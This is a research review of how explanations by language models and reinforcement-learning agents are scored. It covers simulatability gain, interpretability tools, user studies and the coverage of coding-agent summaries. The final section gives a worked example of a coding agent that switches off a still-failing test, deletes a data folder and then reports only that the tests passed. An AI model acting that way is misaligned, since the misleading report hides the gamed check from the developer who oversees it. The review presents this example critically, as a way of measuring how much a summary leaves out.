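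### Simulatability gain

A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would have done without the explanation. If robot A keeps working in 90 of 100 test situations, a reader who always predicts that it will keep working is right 90 per cent of the time without any explanation. Simulatability gain corrects for this by subtracting the no-explanation baseline, which is the reader's accuracy when given everything except the explanation:

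$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

When the baseline is high, even a perfect explanation can produce only a small gain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible, which gives normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

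Suppose a reader predicts whether robot B will recharge in 100 altered situations, and an explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. The gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so NSG is $0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30$, which means that the explanation reduced the number of errors by 30 per cent. From a baseline of 0.50, the same gain would give an NSG of 0.12.

An NSG of 1 means the reader makes no prediction mistakes when given the explanation, 0 means the explanation does not help, and a negative value means it makes predictions worse. NSG becomes unreliable when the baseline accuracy is nearly perfect. From a baseline of 0.98, one more correct prediction in 100 raises NSG by 0.5.

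### Results for 18 language models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured NSG for 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets ask for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh asks whom a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail. Five language models acted as readers, and the paper averaged their results.

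Every model's explanations helped. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG from 11 to 37 per cent. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Explanations after which every reader was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
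| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

Readers predicted the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B equally well when given the explanations. Qwen3-32B has the higher NSG only because readers predicted its behaviour less well without the explanations. So a model with a higher NSG is not necessarily easier to predict.

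NSG also varied between tasks, averaging 43 per cent on the diabetes data and 6 per cent on the car-crash dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30 per cent.

If a model answers the same question differently from run to run, even a perfect explanation cannot bring its NSG to 100 per cent. To estimate this limit, the researchers sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal reader who always predicts the model's most common answer. That reader would score 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the measured values, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

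About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it is better not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. An explanation can count as highly misleading even if the readers would have been wrong without it, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

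To test whether it matters which model wrote an explanation, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families. In one case, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a mix of low pay, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five readers predicted a model's answer about this second employee correctly when they had that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

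The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. But explanations borrowed from other models helped nearly as much: for the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with borrowed ones, so almost nine-tenths of the score did not depend on the model explaining itself. One reason may be that readers without an explanation expect answers to change too often. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different one in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the reader, compared with 12 to 20 per cent when they had the model's explanation. Another model's explanation might also persuade a reader that the answer will stay the same.

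### How the choice of counterfactuals affects the score

Chen and colleagues derive their counterfactuals from the explanation. If a model explains a diagnosis by the patient's age alone, the test questions will be about age. The explanation can then be perfectly precise even if the reader can't tell from it how cholesterol affects the model's diagnosis.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes its counterfactuals from the data instead. For the six datasets about people, the researchers group numerical features such as age into bands and look for real records that differ from the original in at most two features. They also ensure that each group of similar records includes different correct answers. If two patients differ in cholesterol and the explanation does not mention it, the explanation gives the reader little help in making predictions about that pair. This test therefore penalises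 omissions that do not affect precision.

Using real records also avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced an executive on a very low salary and a patient in their thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

If a counterfactual is too far from the original, the reader needs to know more than the explanation can be expected to provide. For example, a model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader also has to guess what figure the model would use for the bill's weight. In a test with Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed counterfactuals to differ from the original in up to one, three and then five features. NSG therefore measures how well an explanation describes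 a model's behaviour close to one ordinary case, and a high score does not show that the explanation would help with a very different one.

The score also depends on what the reader already knows. In the main experiment, readers without the explanation still saw the model's answer to the original question. In a variant with the Qwen3 models, the researchers withheld that answer from these readers, so the gain combined the value of the answer and the explanation. Qwen3-0.6B, which had the lowest NSG in the main experiment, had the highest in this variant. It gives almost the same answer throughout a dataset, so a reader can learn a lot from a single example.

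### Behaviour found in real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested explanations of unexpected things that models do in everyday use. They built CHIVE, an automated pipeline in which one language model investigates another.

CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. The investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to detect the behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, samples 30 responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A judge checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

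In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that generates random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

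Karvonen and colleagues take up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. This gap guards against noise, because with 30 responses to each version the standard error of a measured change can be about 13 points. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator thought each edit worth testing.

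A reader sees the conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The researchers tested whether readers did better with one of three tools that read the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about the activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into features with short labels. Readers could use these tools up to five times per claim, but could not run the model on the edited prompt, since that would have revealed the answer.

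The results cover 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. The score is AUROC, the probability that a reader gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
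| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers restored the claims about Gemma that they had filtered out as vague, hard to reproduce or confounded.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, the researchers found an explicit statement that the edited part caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what a reader could learn from the conversation alone.

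The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit and then tried to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves traces in the activations that are easy to spot because they are unrelated to the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, which the reader can already see.

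The researchers also asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to five reader models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Neither model's explanations improved the readers' predictions before the researchers trained the model on data from CHIVE. Similarly, in an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS (2023), none of the compared explanation methods helped a language model, on average, to predict another model's behaviour better than it could without an explanation.

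### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had an NSG of 29 per cent in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* but did not help readers in the CHIVE test.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. A model that predicts heart disease from about a dozen listed features can name the ones that seem important, and every counterfactual changes features from the same list. An open-ended prompt has no such list. To explain its mistake about the random numbers, Gemma would have had to pick out two names from a 50-line program. CHIVE also looks for unexpected behaviour, which is often a mistake, and a model that could identify the cause of a mistake might not have made it.

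Some results from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* support this view. NSG was only 9 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B on questions about social stereotypes, which do not come from a table of features. But the car-crash dilemmas also had a low NSG, so the cause may be the sensitive subject matter rather than the format.

The two studies also used different baselines. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a reader without the explanation sees only the model's yes-or-no answer. In the CHIVE test, such a reader sees the model's whole response, which can be a few hundred words long and may show how the model approached the task, so an explanation has less to add.

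The strength of the readers probably matters less. Stronger readers do gain less from explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B as a reader by 11.9 percentage points, and that of Gemini 3 Flash, which was much more accurate without them, by 4.8. But in the CHIVE test, the untrained models' explanations did not help even the weakest reader.

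Another difference is that CHIVE's main tests used models without a chain of thought, whereas Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering in the other study. This can't be the only reason, because the Gemma 3 models did not reason before answering and their explanations still had an NSG of up to 37 per cent.

Researchers could test how much each difference matters by asking the same models to explain both kinds of behaviour to the same readers, with and without the full response. The NSG of 29 per cent measures how well Qwen3-8B explains the predictions it makes about people from a short list of features, and the present evidence does not show how well the model explains itself in general.

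### Types of explanation and human readers

The form of an explanation also affects its score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several types of explanation. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and each counterfactual was another question about the same passage. The reader, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the model's exact answer.

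A chain of thought raised the reader's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points, and naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

Much of the benefit of a chain of thought carried over to predicting models that had not written it. Llama 3 8B's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24 points when the reader was predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when it was predicting the other two models. The original and counterfactual questions were about the same passage, so a chain of thought for the first could come close to answering the second. In one case, the model wrote that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine,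 and the counterfactual question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

Other studies did not find the same advantage. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between explanations given before the answer and those given after it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen3 models' explanations for users had a higher NSG than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. The researchers suggest that readers may have found it harder to pick out the relevant parts of the longer texts.

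People may benefit much less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered StrategyQA questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. Each figure comes from 700 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

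Two language models also acted as readers of explanations by GPT-4 and two other models. The explanations raised the stronger reader's score by about 15 percentage points on average and the weaker reader's by about 30. Part of this gain may be due to the scoring, because the model readers could decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker reader scored 40.5 per cent without an explanation, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The explanations may have led these readers to answer more often as well as predict better.

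The type of counterfactual that best showed a benefit from explanations depended on the reader. The weaker model usually gained most when the altered question replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term. For the stronger model, changes such as "all" to "some" were among the most reliable at showing a benefit. People gained most, 6 percentage points, when the altered question included an extra fact. On questions written by GPT-3.5, they did slightly worse with explanations than without them. These differences between human results could be due to chance, because there were only 100 questions of each type.

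The participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. For example, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for eligible students helped one participant predict the model's answer to whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations drew attention to details that sounded relevant but did not determine the model's answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

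## Do explanations help people understand, debug and rely on an agent?

People usually want to understand an agent for a practical reason, such as finding out why it keeps failing or deciding whether to follow its advice. An explanation can improve their predictions of what the agent will do without helping with such tasks. Researchers who explain reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward and penalty, have seldom tested their explanations on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in this field, only 16 of which included a user study.

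### The tasks that researchers set

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify tasks by the purpose of the explanation. "Debugging" covers developers who check an agent before release or investigate a mistake afterwards, and "teaming" covers people who supervise an agent, get help from it or work alongside it. For both, they want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what people think of it.

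The simplest debugging task is to predict the agent's next action, which is easy to score because the researcher only has to run the policy. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who can predict each one may still not know what the goal is. A person can also predict an action correctly while misunderstanding the reason for it. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to explain and predict the behaviour of agents on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. One agent ignored the victims and followed a fixed route. When the language model had examples of this agent's past moves, it predicted the next move correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but it never identified the reason for the move.

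In a goal-prediction task, the reader picks the agent's overall goal from a list. The researcher knows the correct answer because the goal is whatever the agent earned rewards for in training. However, the researcher must train a separate agent for every goal on the list. Readers can also predict a sub-goal, such as the next aisle a warehouse robot will visit. Sub-goals suit long tasks better, but researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's actual sub-goal. In another task, the reader must find a change to the situation that would make the agent act differently.

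To test whether explanations help a person and an agent work as a team, researchers can measure what the two achieve together or count how often they get in each other's way. Gyevnar and Towers imagine a game in which a person controls a villager who farms and an agent controls a soldier who fights off skeletons. Without explanations, the two might stay side by side, which keeps the villager safe but leaves the fields untended. If the soldier explains that it is crossing a bridge to stop an attack, the villager can move to a safe spot and keep farming. However, a high team score does not prove that the explanations worked, because a good team may do well without them.

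Other researchers ask people to find a fault in an agent or to choose between agents. Neither task is in the classification, though both resemble what a developer or buyer would want to do.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues gave the goal-prediction task to 100 people, using agents that play the Atari game Ms. Pacman. The player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, except when an energy pill temporarily turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them. The researchers trained four agents with different rewards. The first earned a point for each dot, the second earned a point for each energy pill and blue ghost, and the third earned half a point for every time step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every time step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

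Participants saw a moment from a game with one of four types of explanation, and chose the agent's goal from a list. They answered four questions for each type, which gave 400 answers per type. They also rated how well they understood each type.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers (guessing: 25%) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar episode | Video of the agent in a similar situation during its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
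| Expected rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A written description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | An image that highlights the parts of the screen with most influence on the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the videos helped participants do better than chance for all four goals, with accuracies from 41 per cent for the dot-eating agent to 69 per cent for the one that hunted pills and ghosts. The expected rewards helped only with the agent that tried to die. Participants recognised it 50.5 per cent of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the minus sign. Accuracy with expected rewards averaged about 30 per cent for the other three goals.

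With descriptions of the next action, participants identified the survival agent 46.5 per cent of the time, but some of this success came from a general preference for the answer "survive", which they chose for 144 of the 400 questions although it was correct for only 100. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal differ from the parts that influence the neural network.

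Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. They felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, although the descriptions barely helped them. They rated the expected rewards lowest but were second most accurate when using them. Ratings of understanding and of ease did not correlate with accuracy. Confidence in individual answers was slightly more informative, at least for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. With descriptions of the next action, only 21 per cent of "very confident" answers were correct.

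The study had no group without explanations, but 25 per cent is a fair baseline. Each of the 20 game moments appeared with all four agents, so the moment alone gave no clue to the goal. The study also didn't compare the best explanation, which was itself footage of the agent, with ordinary clips of the same length. This gap matters more, because the 53 per cent may mean only that people can work out a goal by watching an agent pursue it. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have raised the lower scores.

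### When opinion and performance differ

People can learn from an explanation they do not particularly like. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) explained Pacman agents with counterfactual images, which are screenshots altered to make the agent act differently. For example, if Pacman takes a detour to a pill but would go straight to it in an image with a ghost removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

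The researchers trained three agents, one that focused on blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on staying away from ghosts. Participants saw five typical moments from each agent's games and named the objects that mattered most to it, for a total score of up to 3. The control group, which saw only these moments, averaged 0.80. A group that also saw the new counterfactual images averaged 1.65, and a group with images from an older method averaged 1.18.

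Part of the improvement may be due to who remained in the study. Each group began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the group with the new images and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could apply only to people who had them. This left a group that was more attentive than the control group. The images were also unreliable, since the Pacman agents took the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time when shown them.

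The new images did not make people more satisfied. Huber and colleagues tested only for an increase, and the p-value of 0.996 suggests that satisfaction was lower than in the control group. People who saw the older method's images were significantly less satisfied, averaging 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.77. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images, and the researchers think the extra mental effort may also have lowered satisfaction.

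Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither type of image improved their choices. According to Huber and colleagues, people often assume that the agent that survives longer will also score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by hunting blue ghosts. So someone may understand both agents and still choose the wrong one because they misjudge the game.

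People may also fail to penalise an explanation for being false. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 people to compare pairs of explanations of their search-and-rescue agents, and collected 1,106 answers. They trained a decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules, to imitate the agent, then had a language model write explanations from the relevant rules. Participants liked these explanations at least as much as a human expert's. The researchers also had the language model write explanations from examples of the agent's behaviour alone, and about half of those contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. Participants preferred the rule-based explanations by a similar margin whether or not the rival explanation contained inventions.

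Participants could see what the agent did next, so they could partly check the explanations. The study does not show whether they overlooked the errors or noticed them and found the explanations helpful anyway. Either way, a researcher who relied on their preferences would not have discovered that half of the explanations in one version were partly made up.

An explanation can please people even when it contains no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with 189 people who had to decide when imaginary Americans should start claiming their Social Security pensions. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, to explain a calculator's answers rather than a learned policy. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age to claim. One group received no explanation, and another received an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would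 bring the person the most benefits in the long run. The third received a real reason, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then took a test without explanations.

| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.05 |
| Real reason | 2.52 |

People who received real reasons did significantly better than those who received empty explanations. Compared with people who received no explanations, they earned significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers ($p = 0.036$), but their errors were not significantly smaller ($p = 0.073$). Yet the two groups with explanations rated their satisfaction with the agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

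This satisfaction score averaged three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent and working with it, so it may reflect how much people liked the agent rather than what they learned from it. Other questions were more informative. When Shymanski and colleagues asked whether the explanations had helped, people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32). But people may have credited the explanations when they found the task easy, since the average rating did not differ significantly between real and empty explanations.

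### Finding the cause of a failure

Some explanations improve both people's performance and their opinions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed people what an agent had expected its surroundings to look like. The agent has a world model, a neural network that predicts how an action will change a situation. The researchers trained a second network to work backwards from the action a user wanted the agent to take and generate a picture of the earlier situation in which the agent would have taken it. For example, a user whose warehouse robot ignores a pallet might learn that the robot expected a pallet of another colour.

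In the experiment, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, the survival game that Kim and colleagues used. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that common sense would help little. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to select the object and what had happened to it, and a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected.

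| Change to the kitchen | Correct without expected pictures | Correct with expected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 3% | 27% |
| Needed object moved | 33% | 86% |
| Needed object blocked | 27% | 62% |
| Needed object removed | 42% | 84% |
| All scenarios | 27% | 65% |

The group with the pictures was also more satisfied, reported less mental effort and took no longer to answer. They trusted the agent more too, but it is unclear whether this was justified, since they had just watched it fail four times.

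The improvement is large, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that any alteration would confuse it. The expected pictures therefore showed nearly the original kitchen, and participants could find the alteration by comparing two images. A control group given an ordinary picture of the original kitchen would show how much of the benefit depended on the agent's expectations. The researchers also chose one of the snapshots to show the moment when the agent went wrong, a moment a developer would normally have to find.

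In these scenarios the fault lay in the surroundings. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite an experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021) in which the fault lay in the agent, which played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they had looked at counterfactual images. Huber and colleagues, who compared their method with Olson's, point out that identifying this flaw is easier than working out a strategy. If the ship stays the same across images while everything else changes, a viewer can infer that the agent ignores it.

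### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Rachum and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps someone fix the agent. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, would give a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method to a "coder", a language model that can read and change the agent's code, run experiments and retrain the agent. The coder could use the explanation method repeatedly, for example to check a suspicion raised by an earlier explanation.

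One planned test uses a small grid with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1 and pits that deduct 5. The fault is in the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ times its value. With the normal setting of 0.99, a large treasure five steps away counts for about 9.5 and a small one next to the agent for about 1. With the faulty setting of 0.3, the large treasure counts for only 0.02 and the small one for 0.3, so the agent goes for small treasures instead. In other planned tests, a temperature sensor in a data centre reads five degrees too high, or a traffic-light controller trained at quiet times has to handle rush-hour traffic.

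The score depends on how well the agent performs after the repair, and not on whether the coder can name the fault. Let $P_{\text{broken}}$ be the agent's performance before the repair, $P_{\text{post}}$ its performance afterwards and $P_{\text{clean}}$ the performance of an agent without the fault. The repair score is

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right),$$

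where "clip" means that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. For example, if the broken agent earns 10 points, the healthy one 50 and the repaired one 40, the score is $30/40 = 0.75$.

A skilled coder might achieve this without any explanation, so the benchmark includes a control in which the coder has only the code, the agent and its environment. If the coder repairs the same agent to 30 points without an explanation, the score is 0.50, and the explanation method's contribution is the difference of 0.25. This control serves the same purpose as the no-explanation baseline in a prediction test. It is particularly important for faults such as a wrong discount factor, which an experienced coder might spot by reading the code.

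In a second control, which the researchers call a cheat oracle, the coder receives a plain description of the fault. Its score shows how hard the repair is even when the fault is known. If the coder scores only 0.60 with this description, a method that reaches 0.55 helps almost as much as the description does. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method because retraining results vary.

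The researchers predict that different methods will help with different faults, so no single ranking of the methods will hold for every fault. They also expect at least one method to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause of the fault. To detect this, they will also report scores without the lower limit of 0.

The August 2026 paper describes EvalXRL's design but reports no results, leaving the pilot run to a follow-up paper. The researchers acknowledge that a language model may benefit from different explanations than a person would, and plan to compare its verdicts with those of about 12 people who have programming experience. They think a method that fails to help the language model is unlikely to help a human developer, but this is doubtful for videos and heatmaps, which people may read more easily than a language model can. The scores will also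 depend on the quality of each method's instructions and on how many of the planted faults were in the language model's training data.

### Relying on answers that may be wrong

A person who relies on an AI system appropriately accepts its answer when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Suppose the system is right in a share $q$ of cases. Let $A$ be the share of its right answers that people accept, and $R$ the share of its wrong answers that they replace with the correct one. Their accuracy is then

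$$\text{accuracy} = qA + (1-q)R.$$

An explanation that makes people trust an agent more tends to make them accept more of its correct outputs but catch fewer of its errors, so their overall accuracy can stay the same.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, measured these effects with students. The explanations justified single answers and did not describe a policy. In the first experiment, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

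Two larger experiments compared groups of 20 people who received different kinds of support. One used visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

| Task and support | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
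| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw an explanation corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers from the AI, while people who saw the model's probability for each option corrected 30 of 80. An early version of the paper concluded that explanations made people worse at recovering from the AI's errors. The revised version describes this only as a pattern in the data, because the differences in error correction were not statistically significant. Showing people explanations, heatmaps or probabilities also did not significantly improve their accuracy on the puzzles compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

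On the LSAT questions, explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, but the evidence for the second effect is uncertain. The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. The result also depends on only four questions with wrong answers, and people may have caught those errors because the explanations for them happened to be weak.

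Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because readers can check each step against the text, but have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Probabilities may have been less useful on the LSAT questions because the model often gave its wrong answers high probabilities. But the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

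Other recent studies found less benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not clearly improve their decisions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer did no better than those who saw only the answer. The sample was far larger than in Cohen and colleagues' study, so the gain of 24 percentage points there probably depended heavily on the particular questions and explanations used. It would be unwise to expect the same gain on verbal problems in general.

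## How well do explanations cover what an agent did over a long task?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs software for a developer. It may take hundreds of actions before it reports back, and the developer often reads only its closing summary. Because the summary is short, it has to leave out most of those actions, even if it is accurate.

Coverage puts a number on this. Let $L$ be the log, which lists every action the agent took, and let $M$ be the actions in $L$ that at least one statement in the summary refers to, correctly or not. Then

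$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M|}{|L|}.$$

The precision of a summary is the share of its statements that are true, whereas Chen and colleagues' precision concerned a reader's inferences.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that misreads dates, and takes ten actions:

1. It reads the bug report.
2. It opens the date module.
3. It runs the tests, and two fail.
4. It edits the date module.
5. It runs the tests again, and one still fails.
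6. It switches off the failing test.
7. It runs the remaining tests, and none fail.
8. It deletes a folder of sample data.
9. It saves the changes to the project's history.
10. It uploads them to the team's shared copy.

| Summary | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A: "I edited the date module. The final test run had no failures." | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B: One statement about each action, three of them false | 0.7 | 1.0 |
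| C: Summary A, plus the first three actions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D: Summary A, plus "I switched off a test that still failed." | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Summary A is entirely true, but a developer who reads it will probably think the bug is gone. Summary D corrects that impression, but Summary C does not, even though it has higher coverage than D.

### How much coding agents report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured coverage in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the agent logs these calls automatically, so the log does not depend on the agent's account of its work.

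In the 5,115 sessions with a log and a usable summary, the summary referred to an average of 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions, with a median of 5.1 per cent. Coverage was only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so low coverage is only a weak sign that the code will be changed or removed.

The method keeps these figures low because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A claim like "I updated all twelve test files" would count as covering only one. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims, so four claims could cover no more than 4/59, or 6.8 per cent, of such a session.

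The researchers also gave each summary to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the summary implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. If the log has $n$ actions, the model lists $k$, and $m$ of those match by type, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+k}.$$

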